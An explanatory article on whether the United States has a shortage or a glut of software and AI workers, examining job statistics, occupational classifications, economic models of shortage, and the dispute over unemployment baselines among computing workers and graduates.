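# Is There a Shortage or a Glut of Software and AI Workers? The Evidence and How It Is Measured

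## The dispute and the statistics it draws on

Employers, worker advocates, economists and immigration campaigners in the United States have argued for decades about whether the country has too few or too many people who can build software. To economists, a shortage means that employers want to hire more qualified people at the going wage than will accept it. A glut, or surplus, means that more qualified people want the work at that wage than employers will hire. As of late 2026, each side has new evidence.

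In a Linux Foundation survey of 400 people worldwide who hire, train or manage technical staff, 47% of organisations rated themselves understaffed in AI and machine-learning engineering (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, *2026 State of Tech Talent Report*, 2026). The unemployment rate for recent American graduates in computer science and computer engineering was about 7.1%, according to the Associated Press article *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). The latest rate for recent graduates of all subjects was 5.2%, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in the FingerLakes1.com article *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

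Part of the apparent contradiction arises because the figures cover different people. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, told Hollingsworth and Forster that the industry now wants people who can oversee AI tools and question their output, and that experienced workers more often have those skills. A firm can lack such people while a new graduate sends out hundreds of applications and gets no reply. This doesn't settle how large the shortage and the surplus are, how long the mismatch will last, or what, if anything, governments should do about it.

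### Who holds which position

Employers and their associations have usually argued that there is a general shortage, and in 2022 strong figures supported them. That year the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* published an article by Ron Hira, a political scientist at Howard University, who largely denied that the country was short of scientists, engineers and programmers. The magazine then published replies under the title *A STEM Workforce Debate*. In one, a labour economist at the University of Kansas agreed with most of Hira's approach but pointed out that advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed were 93.7% above their February 2020 level.

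By 2026 the employers' case had changed. In the foreword to Gerosa and colleagues' report, Clyde Seepersad of the Linux Foundation wrote that organisations suffer less from a lack of people than from a lack of capability, meaning staff who can run AI systems reliably and securely. The Linux Foundation sells training and certificates, and the report recommends training, which is a reason to read the survey with some care, though not to dismiss it.

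Worker advocates tend to see a glut, or at least think better pay would cure any shortage. In the 2022 exchange, the policy director of American Compass, a think tank that wants conservatives to side with labour more often, endorsed Hira's argument that pay in technical jobs had been largely flat for years because employers met their needs with cheaper contractors and guest workers. The director also endorsed Hira's claim that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had misused unemployment data to suggest a shortage of computing workers when there was a surplus. More recently, advocates have pointed to jobless graduates and layoffs at large technology firms.

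Other analysts, including many who work with detailed hiring data, think both sides add together things that should be counted separately. The president of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that there are "different gaps for different skills", so the number of computing degrees may match demand overall while very few people can do one particular job. This is the easiest way to reconcile the 2026 evidence, and probably the most popular. It is also hard to refute, since almost any skill will look scarce if it is defined narrowly enough. The institute's president also chaired Lightcast, which sells data on job advertisements sorted by skill.

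A fourth group thinks the trouble will pass. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the trade unions, argues in *Class of 2026* that young graduates are struggling because employers in nearly every industry are hiring less and workers are staying put, not because of a structural change such as AI. This is plausible for young graduates in general but fits computing less well. Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimate in *AI and Coder Employment* that employment in programming-heavy jobs has grown about 3% a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after adjusting for conditions in the industries that employ coders. The number of coders was still rising, but much more slowly than before.

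Advocates of skilled immigration often reject the question itself. A senior fellow at the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours more such immigration, replied to Hira that "shortage" is the wrong way to think about scientists and engineers, because markets tend to clear and the economy has no fixed number of jobs for them. The fellow proposed asking instead whether the country would gain from having more of them and whether they have rewarding careers. A country could indeed gain from another ten thousand engineers without having a shortage. But a graduate who cannot find a first job, or an official deciding whether an occupation belongs on a shortage list, still needs to know whether there is a shortage.

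### Earlier shortages and what followed them

The argument has come round several times, and loud claims of shortage have tended to come during booms.

In the 1950s, with the Cold War driving military research, American employers and officials warned that the country was training too few engineers, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 made the warnings louder. Around 1970 the government cut aerospace and defence spending, and many engineers lost their jobs.

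In 1997 the Information Technology Association of America, an industry lobby, said companies could not fill a huge number of computing jobs. Congress raised the annual limit on H-1B visas, the main temporary work visas for jobs that need a degree, in 1998 and again in 2000, the year technology shares began to collapse. Within two or three years many programmers were out of work, and for much of the decade students avoided computer science.

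Employers again complained of a shortage in the 2010s, when smartphones, cloud computing and social media set off another hiring boom. According to Hollingsworth and Forster, the United States had about 362,000 recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering by 2024, three times as many as a decade earlier.

The pandemic then pushed demand higher still. Advertisements for software developers on Indeed peaked in early 2022. Rachitsky (2026), who writes a newsletter for product managers, reports in *State of the tech job market* that American companies hired about 239,000 software engineers at the 2022 peak and about 113,000 in the year to April 2026. Students have noticed the decline, and by the spring of 2026 enrolment in computing at four-year colleges had dropped by 8.4%.

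This pattern arises partly because a degree takes about four years. Students who chose computer science at the top of the market in 2022 graduated in 2026, when employers were hiring half as many engineers. Firms may well have been short of programmers in 1999 and 2021, as people claimed at the time, but the reversals show that even a real shortage is a poor guide to the market that today's first-year students will meet.

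### Which jobs are meant

American statistical agencies sort jobs by the Standard Occupational Classification, a government list with a code and a short definition for each occupation. Its group of computing occupations extends far beyond people who write software to include support staff, network administrators, database specialists and testers. Four occupations in the group matter most in this dispute.

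- Software developers analyse what users need and design and build software to meet it, in the official wording that the reference site World Of Taxonomy reproduces.
- Computer programmers write and test code, usually from specifications that developers have drawn up.
- Computer systems analysts study how an organisation uses its computers and work out how to improve the system.
- Computer and information research scientists do research on computing itself, often with a doctorate.

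In practice, the line between developers and programmers is faint. The *Computer Programmers* page of O*NET OnLine, the Labor Department's occupational database, lists "Java Developer" among the usual titles for a programmer. Yet the official numbers for the two occupations differ sharply. In 2025 VICE, following the *Washington Post*, reported that programming jobs had fallen by 27.5% in two years while developer jobs had fallen by 0.3%. Headlines saying that a quarter of all programming jobs had disappeared were correct about the official programmer category but misleading about the trade as a whole. Weighting the two declines by Crane and Soto's figures for 2022, which show nearly five developers for every programmer, gives a combined fall of about 5%. The government's forecasts for the two occupations also differ. For 2023 to 2033, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of 17.9%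 for developers and a loss of 9.6% for programmers, though those projections have since been replaced.

When Crane and Soto tried to define a "coder", their method gave software developers a rather low score for programming because the official task list for developers includes so much design work and so many client meetings. Crane and Soto overrode the score after checking how developers describe their own duties. They also found that about 40% of coders work in computer systems design and related services, which is largely contract work for other firms. Many commentators use the "information sector" as a stand-in for technology, but it excludes that industry, so a count of the sector's jobs leaves out the largest single group of coders.

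Job statistics have no settled category for an "AI engineer." The current federal occupational classification dates from 2018, and the next version is due in 2027 for use from 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* page. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complains in *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications* that newer roles such as large language model engineer are missing from the list or too thinly described. Someone who trains machine-learning models may therefore be counted as a software developer, a research scientist or a data scientist, and the classification puts data scientists with mathematicians, outside the computing group. Private firms use their own categories. Lightcast's *List of changes in LOT v7* includes machine learning, deep learning and natural language processing engineers under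 "Artificial Intelligence Engineer." Other firms may define the job differently, and a company that renames its data scientists "AI engineers" will increase apparent demand without hiring anyone.

In 1993, the National Academies' *Computing Professionals* already observed that these occupations were hard to classify because they were changing dramatically. Existing jobs can also be reclassified when the work hasn't changed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that since July 2026 the Labor Department's database has listed systems analysts among the jobs that usually need a four-year degree, a step above their previous level. The change affects employers who sponsor foreign workers.

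### Where the numbers come from

Official unemployment rates come from the Current Population Survey, which asks a sample of households each month who has a job and who is looking for one. The survey classifies employed people by their current job and unemployed people by their last one, so a laid-off programmer who now drives a delivery van counts as an employed driver, and a graduate who has never worked has no occupation. People who want a job but have stopped looking do not count as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that adding people who report wanting a job raises the rate for recent graduates by nearly two percentage points. Each month's sample includes few unemployed people from any single occupation, so an occupation's rate fluctuates a lot. Data for October 2025 are missing because of the government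 shutdown, and Crane and Soto estimated them from the months on either side.

The monthly survey does not record what people studied, so researchers use the American Community Survey, a much larger yearly survey by the Census Bureau that records graduates' field of degree. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, the source of most headlines about jobless computing graduates, uses it for its figures by subject. These data take time to appear, so the 7% rate for computer science that Ngo (2026) reported in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* was for 2024. The New York Fed's 5.2% rate for all recent graduates is for 2026 and comes from a different survey, so comparing the two rates mixes both years and surveys. "Recent" graduates are those aged 22 to 27, whenever they earned the degree, so the figures exclude anyone who retrained at 35.

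Data on pay by occupation come mainly from a survey of employers, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics. Employers report how many people they have in each occupation and what those people earn. The survey does not record age, education or experience, and it leaves out the self-employed. It also excludes most bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's income at the biggest technology firms. The survey merges some small occupations and has no wage estimate for others, according to the Department of Labor's *FINAL OEWS Technical Release Notes for July 2026 Wage Year*. The estimates in force until June 2027 date from May 2025.

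Payroll records come from companies that process other firms' wages. They follow the same employers month by month and show each worker's age and job, so researchers can compare beginners with older colleagues inside one firm, which the public household survey does not allow. But the records cover only the processor's clients, so when a young developer disappears from them, researchers cannot tell whether that person is unemployed, studying for a master's degree or working for a firm that uses a different processor.

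Online job advertisements are the quickest measure of what employers say they want. But one advertisement may represent ten jobs or none, and firms fill some jobs without advertising. CV databases, which companies compile largely from online professional profiles, record hires, departures and promotions. They miss people who have no profile, and their records can be wrong because some people update their profiles late or inflate their job titles.

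These last two kinds of data can contradict each other. In Rachitsky's report, openings for engineers at technology companies rose by 44% from January 2024 while hires fell by 17%, and Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to hire. That may be right, but the count of openings is worldwide and the count of hires is American, so some of the gap could be jobs advertised outside the United States, and some could be jobs that companies are in no hurry to fill.

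## What economists mean by a shortage of workers

Rachitsky's figures show openings rising while hiring falls. Whether this is a shortage depends on the pay employers offer and on what "shortage" means. Economists worked most of this out in the 1950s, in a debate about engineers much like the current one about programmers. In *Demand and Supply*, part of a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Blank and Stigler (1957) complained that people who spoke of a shortage seldom defined it, and they found three meanings in use.

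### Three meanings

One meaning is a shortfall against a social goal, regardless of pay. A country might want enough engineers to fight a major war in a particular way, or ten per cent more than a hostile power has. Blank and Stigler left this meaning aside because nobody agreed on the goal. This kind of shortage can also exist while engineers are losing their jobs. A recession was costing some engineers their jobs while the warnings that followed Sputnik continued, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (1958).

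By a shortage, economists usually mean excess demand, where employers want to hire more workers at the current wage than are willing to work for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that firms would employ 1.9 million developers at $130,000 a year, but only 1.75 million people would do the work for that pay. The shortage is 150,000. If raising pay to $140,000 attracts another 100,000 people and reduces the number of developers firms want by 50,000, the shortage disappears. Blank and Stigler expected pay to rise in this way unless something stopped it, as wage regulation did in the Second World War. More recently, *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) adds that the imbalance must be sustained, and that it concerns working conditions as well as pay.

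Blank and Stigler preferred a third meaning, which Folk (1968) calls a "salary-rise shortage" in the NASA-funded study *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*. It occurs when the supply of workers grows more slowly than the number employers would want at the salaries of the recent past. Pay then rises, and employers give some of the work to less-trained, lower-paid people. If pay rises quickly, no post need stay empty, because every firm can hire everyone it wants at the new rate.

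Claims like "the country needs a million more programmers" are common in speeches and lobbying papers. This one mentions no wage, so as it stands it cannot be a claim of excess demand. It would be one if the speaker meant that firms have a million funded posts they cannot fill at today's pay. On the invented figures above, closing a gap that size would take a raise of about $67,000 per programmer. If the speaker meant a salary-rise shortage, the claim would imply that programmers' pay is already rising much faster than other people's. Most speakers probably mean neither, and have in mind a national goal or a forecast.

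Forecasts deserve some suspicion. Folk explains that forecasters usually estimate requirements by extending past ratios of engineers to total employment, estimate supply by extending past numbers of degrees, and subtract one from the other, and that the requirements tend to come out larger. Forecasts can also be too low. In 1949 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the country to have 450,000 engineers by 1960, but Blank and Stigler point out that it already had about 475,000 by 1950. According to an essay published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, many people in the 1980s predicted a seller's market for scientists, but unemployment among new PhDs in technical fields jumped instead.

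A shortage in the sense of excess demand tends to correct itself. In *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, a paper from the policy institute RAND, Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003) describe how this happens. When employers compete for too few people, salaries rise and unemployment falls, students notice, and more of them choose the field. A shortage that is only a missed goal, such as a government's wish for a million more programmers, does not set off this process. Butz and colleagues conclude that the government would have to raise demand for programmers, for instance by spending more on research, or make their training cheaper.

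### A shortage that lasts

Blank and Stigler used pay to test for a shortage of engineers and found none, at least up to 1955. Since 1929, engineers' salaries had fallen by about a third relative to the earnings of the average employee. They recovered slightly after the Korean War began, but Blank and Stigler thought the rise was too small to matter. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, replied that employers had begun to complain only after that war, so the small recovery was the relevant evidence. Using figures that ran into the 1960s, Folk found that engineers' pay had kept rising relative to that of wage earners, though not relative to other professions, and judged that Blank and Stigler "simply published too soon". Testing for a shortage with relative pay requires choosing a starting year, and in this case the result depended on that choice.

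Arrow and Capron also explained how a shortage could last without wage controls. They had been working on the question at RAND, where Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked in what sense a shortage could exist. Their answer was a "dynamic shortage", in which demand keeps rising and pay keeps rising in response without catching up. Pay lags because people take time to react. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, summarises the delays: a firm must notice that it cannot hire at its present salary, then decide how much more to offer and for how many posts, and then workers elsewhere must hear of the offer and act on it.

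The simplest version has one market and three equations:

D = d + et − bp

S = c + ap

dp/dt = k(D − S)

D is the number of workers employers want, S is the number of people willing to work in the occupation, p is yearly pay and t is time in years. The constants d and c set the starting levels of demand and supply. If pay stays the same, employers want e more workers each year. Every extra $1,000 of pay reduces the number of workers they want by b and increases the number willing to work by a. In the last equation, pay rises in proportion to the shortage, D − S, at a speed set by k.

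Call the shortage X. Subtracting supply from demand gives

X = (d − c) + et − (a + b)p

and X therefore changes over time at the rate

dX/dt = e − (a + b)dp/dt = e − k(a + b)X.

If the market begins in balance, the shortage X starts at zero and at first grows by e a year. As it grows, pay rises faster and closes more of the gap each year, until the shortage levels off at X = e/[k(a + b)]. Pay is then rising by kX, or e/(a + b), a year.

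Suppose employers want 60,000 more developers every year (e = 60, counting in thousands) and each $1,000 rise in pay closes 15,000 of the gap (a + b = 15), as in the invented case above. Suppose also that k is 0.05, so every thousand unfilled posts push pay up by $50 a year. The shortage settles at 60/(0.05 × 15) = 80, or 80,000 unfilled posts, and pay then rises by 60/15 = 4, or $4,000 a year. The shortage reaches about 42,000 posts after one year, 62,000 after two and 76,000 after four. From then on, each year's raise of about $4,000 closes nearly all of the 60,000 gap that growing demand adds, and pay stays about $5,300 below the level that would fill every post.

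If employers react twice as fast, so that k doubles, the shortage halves to 40,000, but pay still ends up rising by $4,000 a year. Arrow (1958) proved in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* that the same holds for many linked markets. The long-run growth of pay therefore cannot by itself show how large a shortage is, or even that any posts are empty. If k is very large, pay rises by the same $4,000 a year with hardly any vacancies, which would be a salary-rise shortage without excess demand.

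As long as k is above zero, a lasting shortage must come with rising pay, so flat pay is much stronger evidence against a lasting shortage than rising pay is for one. The model leaves out inflation and general wage growth, so in practice the occupation's pay has to rise faster than pay elsewhere. Critics of the employers' case rely on this argument when they point to flat pay, and it is a good one unless something is keeping pay from responding. For the same reason, Veneri, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, included fast wage growth in a three-part test for shortages, along with fast job growth and low unemployment. A shortage also lasts only if demand keeps rising. If demand stops growing in the example, the 80,000 unfilled posts shrink to 38,000 after one year and about 8,000 after three.

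### Why pay may fail to rise

Institutions can hold back the market's response to a shortage. In the 1960s Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel studied six skilled and technical occupations in the Chicago and St Louis areas to learn how shortages could exist alongside high unemployment. In their definition, which Veneri quotes, a shortage is an extended period in which employers cannot hire enough qualified people at going wages for posts that they have budgeted for and need to fill. Franke and Sobel found that market pressure did work to reduce shortages, but that the response was often "delayed and sluggish" and that changes in relative pay played only a minor part. This could mean that raising relative pay would not have worked, or only that employers made little use of it.

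Schools are the clearest case. Folk describes American school districts in the 1950s and 1960s that paid all teachers on one scale, could not match what industry offered people with mathematics degrees, and staffed classes with untrained teachers. A public agency that hires programmers on a fixed scale could be short of them for years for the same reason. But as Blank and Stigler argued about defence contractors, whose salaries the Air Force could review, employers who hold pay down create a shortage for themselves, not for the whole market.

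Veneri also gives another reason a private firm may avoid raising pay. If it pays more to attract new people, it may have to pay its existing staff more too. Suppose a firm has 50 developers on $120,000 and wants five more, who will come for $130,000. The five new salaries cost $650,000. Raising the other 50 to the same level costs another $500,000, so each new developer costs the firm $230,000, and it may well prefer to leave the posts open. It may also offer a joining bonus, which it need not match for existing staff and which may not appear in figures for base pay. Blank and Stigler were not persuaded that the need to raise existing staff's pay holds firms back. In a competitive market, they said, experienced engineers can get the market rate elsewhere, so an employer must pay it to them whether or not it raises the pay of newcomers. That seems right over several years, but less so over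 one or two.

Economists say an employer has monopsony power when it is so large in its local market, or its staff would find it so hard to leave, that it can hire more people only by raising pay for everyone. It stops hiring when the full cost of one more worker, including those raises, equals what that worker brings in. It would still take more people at its current wage, so it can truthfully report vacancies for years while pay stays flat. This is excess demand, but higher pay would eliminate it without any increase in the number of graduates.

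Economists disagree about how often this happens. Blank and Stigler thought it could not explain much, since the largest private employer had only about 2% of the country's engineers. Modestino (2015), in *Middle Skill Workers in Today's Job Market*, also treats it as rare. However, firms can get some of the same power by agreeing not to compete for workers. Blank and Stigler mention an alleged pact among aircraft makers in the early 1950s not to hire one another's engineers, and in 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies give up agreements not to approach one another's staff. Because so many firms employ programmers, monopsony is a weak explanation for flat pay across the whole country. It is more plausible for a rare specialism that only a handful of firms hire.

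Slow training causes a different problem, in which pay rises but too many students then enter the field. Students choose a subject based on current pay and graduate four years later. Economists call the resulting cycle of shortage and glut a cobweb, after the shape it makes on a supply-and-demand diagram. Richard Freeman applied the idea to engineering degrees in *The Market for College-Trained Manpower* (1971).

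In an invented example of the mechanism, 100,000 people graduate in computing in a normal year and start on $80,000. Each extra 1,000 graduates lowers starting pay by $250, and each extra $1,000 of starting pay draws 2,000 more students into the subject. A one-year boom lifts starting pay to $100,000, and then demand returns to normal.

| Year | New graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (boom) | 100,000 | $100,000 |
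| 4 | 140,000 | $70,000 |
| 8 | 80,000 | $85,000 |
| 12 | 110,000 | $77,500 |

The students the boom attracted enter the job market in year 4, long after the boom has ended, and depress pay. Low pay discourages the next set of students, so by year 8 employers are paying above the normal rate for a small class and can complain of a shortage, although demand has not changed since the boom ended. If pay stays at $80,000 in year 4 instead of falling, employers hire only 100,000 of that year's class, leaving 40,000 without jobs. The swings die down in this example because each is half the size of the one before. If students responded more than twice as strongly to pay, the swings would grow.

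The model assumes that students don't check how many others are enrolling. Those who did would expect the crowd in year 4 and might choose something else. There are also more ways into software than into engineering. Veneri noted in 1999 that there was no accepted single way to prepare for a computing job, and people who teach themselves or retrain can arrive well before the next graduating class. Still, computing enrolment has surged after booms and slumped after busts, much as in the table. Under the model, the present fall in enrolment would mean a smaller class and better prospects around 2030, provided that demand holds up. According to Blank and Stigler, new engineers made up less than 5% of the profession each year, so even a badly timed class changed the total little, and much of the damage from such a cycle therefore falls on beginners.

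### Tight markets, weaker applicants and mismatches

Employers also use "shortage" for situations other than excess demand. Some vacancies exist in any healthy market because people change jobs and firms take time to replace them. Barnow and colleagues acknowledge that no precise line separates a tight market, where hiring is slow and expensive, from a shortage. In practice, they looked at what employers did. A firm that is short of workers will usually advertise more widely, use more overtime, lower its minimum requirements, train people, raise pay or turn work away. Around the time of the 2007 to 2009 recession, they studied home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special education teachers and found no shortage in any of these occupations, though physical therapists were very hard to hire. By this standard, a software company that says it cannot find people but has not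 changed its pay, requirements or training has probably not been very short of them.

A fall in the quality of applicants is different from a shortage. Veneri observes that when workers are plentiful, employers get used to a certain standard. When the market tightens, they must pay more to get it or settle for someone less than ideal. If that person can do the job, there was no shortage in the economist's sense, even if the manager is disappointed. Whether there is a shortage therefore depends on who decides what "can do the job" means. Folk's list of popular uses of the word includes a "limited pool of ability", meaning a lack of extremely able scientists and engineers. A company that will consider only the best one in a hundred programmers will be short of them in any market, and a larger graduating class would help it only a little.

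Modestino uses "labour shortage" to mean too few workers and "skills mismatch" to mean too few workers with a particular set of skills. If AI specialists are scarce while new graduates are unemployed, there are two markets, one with excess demand and one with excess supply. Official statistics often combine them. Barnow and colleagues complain that the government's classification puts all computer programmers in one occupation, when employers are looking for people with particular skills, such as Java.

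A mismatch should still affect pay. In Arrow's version of the model with many markets, workers can move between related specialisms and employers can substitute one kind of worker for another. A shortage in one specialism then raises pay in the others, even where demand is not growing, because people leave for the better-paid work. If AI specialists are scarce and ordinary developers could learn the work fairly quickly, ordinary developers' pay should rise too. If it does not, either the two groups are poor substitutes for each other or demand for ordinary developers is falling. The word "mismatch" covers both explanations, though a student would need quite different advice in each case.

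### What counts as a glut

The word "glut" has the same three meanings in reverse. To illustrate a glut relative to a social goal, Blank and Stigler quote William Petty, who proposed in 1662 to calculate how many physicians England needed, train that number, and so be rid of an "infinite swarm of vain pretenders". People who complain that too many weak students are taking computing degrees usually mean something similar, which has little to do with whether the graduates can find work.

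If a shortage means excess demand, the corresponding glut consists of people who are qualified and would work at the going wage but get no offer. It excludes a graduate who cannot program, one who holds out for $150,000 when beginners get $80,000, and one who has taken a better-paid job in a bank.

In the Arrow–Capron equations, a glut is a negative X, and pay falls. Real firms seldom cut pay in dollars, because managers dislike cutting the salaries of people they want to keep. Instead, pay grows more slowly than elsewhere, and the rest of the adjustment comes through unemployment and people giving up on the field. Some of the adjustment also happens inside firms, where it is hard for outsiders to see. The National Academies note that when engineers with doctorates are plentiful, employers may move them into sales or administration, or give them less equipment and technical help.

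Butz and colleagues regard rising unemployment in one field while the wider economy does well as a strong sign of a surplus. They thought they saw this in the 1990s among chemists and new PhDs in mathematics and biomedicine. But when employers everywhere are hiring less, as they were for young graduates in 2026, rising unemployment among programmers could come from the general slowdown. Only the part that exceeds the rise in other fields is evidence of a glut of programmers.

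The opposite of a salary-rise shortage occurs when supply grows faster than demand and relative pay gradually falls. This can continue for a long time without much harm. Blank and Stigler described an "increasingly ample supply" of engineers across a quarter of a century, yet in the 1950s the extra pay engineers earned over workers without degrees still covered the cost of their training.

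## Unemployment among programmers and computing graduates

The unemployment rate in computing occupations averaged 3.3% in 2025, a percentage point below the national rate. Employers' advocates take a gap like that as a sign that workers are scarce. Recent computer science graduates had a rate of 7.0% in the latest figures by degree subject, which critics take as a sign of a glut. The two rates do not conflict, since the first covers computing workers of every age and the second covers only recent graduates with one degree.

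### From low unemployment to a shortage

Step by step, the employers' argument runs:

1. Unemployment in computing occupations is below about 4%.
2. About 4% is the national rate at full employment, when most people without a job are simply between jobs.
3. An occupation with a lower rate than that must have more jobs than people to fill them.
4. So computing has a shortage.

The starting figure is usually correct. These averages for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*:

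| Group | Unemployment rate | Unemployed people |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 4.3% | 7,314,000 |
| Management and professional occupations | 2.5% | 1,811,000 |
| Computing and mathematical occupations | 3.3% | 228,000 |
| Software developers | 3.3% | 76,000 |
| Computer programmers | 2.2% | 8,000 |
| Computer systems analysts | 2.6% | 15,000 |
| Software testers | 7.1% | 5,000 |
| Web developers | 10.6% | 8,000 |
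| Accountants and auditors | 2.0% | 35,000 |
| Architecture and engineering occupations | 1.8% | 67,000 |

The Bureau publishes one rate for computing and mathematical occupations together. Nearly nine in ten people in the group work in computing, and without the mathematicians and statisticians the rate would be 3.2%. So computing workers were less likely to be unemployed than the average American worker, but more likely than the average professional.

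They were also worse off than a few years earlier. The computing unemployment rate was between 1.3% and 2.6% from April 2021 to August 2022, and 3.4% in May 2025, slightly above its long-term average of 3.16%, according to monthly figures in YCharts' *US Unemployment Rate*. It was 3.9% in March 2026, up from 3.1% a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the national rate rose only from 4.2% to 4.3%.

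Single-month rates are unreliable, though. In the same March table, the rate for arts, design and media occupations drops from 5.9% to 2.7% in a year, an improvement that is hard to believe. The monthly survey samples about 60,000 households, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). With roughly 1.3 workers in each, it would reach about 3,200 people in computing and mathematical occupations even if every household answered. The margin of error on a change between two Marches would then be about 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the rise from 3.1% to 3.9%. The sample would include about 34 web developers, so their 10.6% rate could mean that only three or four were out of work. Yearly averages for the whole group are much more reliable.

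### Brad Smith, Ron Hira and the right baseline

Brad Smith, then Microsoft's general counsel, made the best-known use of the employers' argument at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 27 September 2012. He was presenting a company report that asked Congress for 20,000 extra H-1B visas a year for foreigners who had graduated from American universities in technical subjects. Smith said unemployment in computing occupations was only 3.4%, and since full employment was traditionally about 4%, "that tells us that we have a shortage" (transcript, Brookings, *Education and Immigration Reform*, 2012).

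Hira (2022), in *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?*, replied that Smith was wrong to use the national unemployment rate as a benchmark, because it averages all workers and some occupations always have rates far below it. By Smith's reasoning, Hira pointed out, lawyers and accountants would be in severe shortage every year. Hira put full employment in computing at about 2% unemployment and so considered 3.4% a sign of a slump.

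The 2% came from *STEM labor shortages?*, a memo the Economic Policy Institute published soon after Smith's speech. (Hira is also a research associate at the institute.) The memo looked at the periods since the 2001 recession when the national unemployment rate was between 4% and 5%, which it treated as full employment. In those periods the rate in computing and mathematical occupations never exceeded 2.4%, or 2.2% for workers with degrees.

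Hira was right that occupations need their own unemployment baselines. In a steady market, an occupation's unemployment rate is roughly the share of its workers who become unemployed in a year multiplied by the fraction of a year they take to find work. Suppose that 10% of developers and 30% of cashiers become unemployed each year, and that both groups take ten weeks to find a job. The developers' rate is 0.10 × 10/52, or 1.9%, and the cashiers' rate is 0.30 × 10/52, or 5.8%. Developers are no scarcer than cashiers in this example, but their rate is lower because they lose or leave their jobs less often. For any occupation with stable jobs, then, a rate below the national one doesn't show that there are more jobs than people.

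The 2% baseline rests on the institute's assumption that the market for programmers was in balance whenever the national economy was at full employment. If programmers were scarce in those years, the balanced rate is somewhat higher than 2%, but the unemployment figures alone are not enough to tell. Hira allowed that a rate staying far below 2%, together with fast-rising pay, might indicate a shortage. In the first eight months of 2022, advertisements for software engineers were nearly double their pre-pandemic level. Even in this hiring market, the strongest in years, the monthly unemployment rates averaged 1.8%, only a little below what the institute considered normal. Some people are always between jobs, so a rate of about 2% has little room to fall further, however badly employers want staff. The unemployment rate is therefore more useful for detecting slack than for detecting a shortage.

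A second test in the institute's memo does not depend on the choice of a baseline. If computing workers were scarce, their unemployment should stay low when the national rate climbs. After the 2007 to 2009 recession, unemployment did not stay low among graduates in technical occupations of all kinds, rising from 1.4% just before the recession to 3.4% in 2011. The same test now weighs against employers' claims of a shortage. Between the first eight months of 2022 and all of 2025, the national rate rose about 0.6 points, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, while the computing rate rose 1.5 points, from 1.8% to 3.3%. Computing unemployment was still below the national rate in 2025, but by about 1 point instead of about 1.9.

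An average over six million people may hide a shortage of one kind of specialist, but such a shortage would not support Smith's argument, which was about computing occupations as a whole.

### How the last-job rule lowers the rate

Even a perfect baseline would leave a problem with what the occupational rate counts, because the survey goes by a person's latest job.

Suppose a town has 1,000 developers and 40 of them are out of work, an unemployment rate of 4%. If 20 of the 40 give up on software and become cashiers, the town has 980 developers, 20 of them unemployed, and the rate falls to about 2% even though no software employer has hired anyone. If ten of the new cashiers are then laid off, they count as unemployed cashiers, and the developers' rate doesn't change. The survey also counts people as employed if they did any paid work in the week in question, so a developer whose only work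 is two hours of tutoring a week counts as employed.

Something like this may explain why computer programmers had an unemployment rate of only 2.2% in 2025, lower than software developers, even though the number of programming jobs had recently fallen by more than a quarter in two years. By Smith's test, programmers would have been scarcer than software developers.

It may also explain some recent falls in reported unemployment. CompTIA, which sells technology training and certificates, uses the government survey to calculate an unemployment rate for its own list of technology occupations. That rate was 4% in November 2025, according to CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring*. By July 2026 it was 2.8%, down from 2.9% in June, according to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS (2026), which concludes that many displaced workers were finding new posts quickly. But employment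 in the same occupations fell by about 26,000 in July. If both figures are accurate, some of those workers must have left technology jobs. The national rate can fall for the same reason. It fell to 4.0% in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, in a month when employers cut 6,000 jobs and the labour force shrank by about 178,000.

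The unemployment rate for computing occupations also misses new graduates who have never had a job or have worked only in other fields. In 2025, 770,000 of the 7.3 million unemployed had never had a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*, and so had no occupation. An unemployed computer science graduate who has only had summer jobs in a café is counted as a café worker.

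The size of this effect depends on how many such graduates there are. Hollingsworth and Forster counted about 362,000 recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering in 2024. At an unemployment rate of about 7%, at most about 25,000 of them were unemployed. If the survey missed them all, including them would raise the 2025 rate for computing and mathematical occupations from 3.3% to 3.6%. The occupational rate could therefore be low even if beginners were doing very badly, because there are so few of them compared with the six million people already in computing jobs. The employers' figure does show that there was no huge pool of unemployed people with computing experience in 2025.

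### From jobless graduates to a glut

The critics' argument needs more steps than its usual one-line form suggests:

1. Recent computing graduates have a high unemployment rate.
2. The rate is high because of their field, beyond what other young graduates face.
3. Those without work are qualified and would take a computing job at the going wage.
4. Their position is typical of software workers in general.
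5. So there is a glut of software workers.

The argument's weakest claim is that recent computing graduates are typical of software workers, since experienced workers had an unemployment rate of about 3% at the time. At most, the argument can show a glut of beginners.

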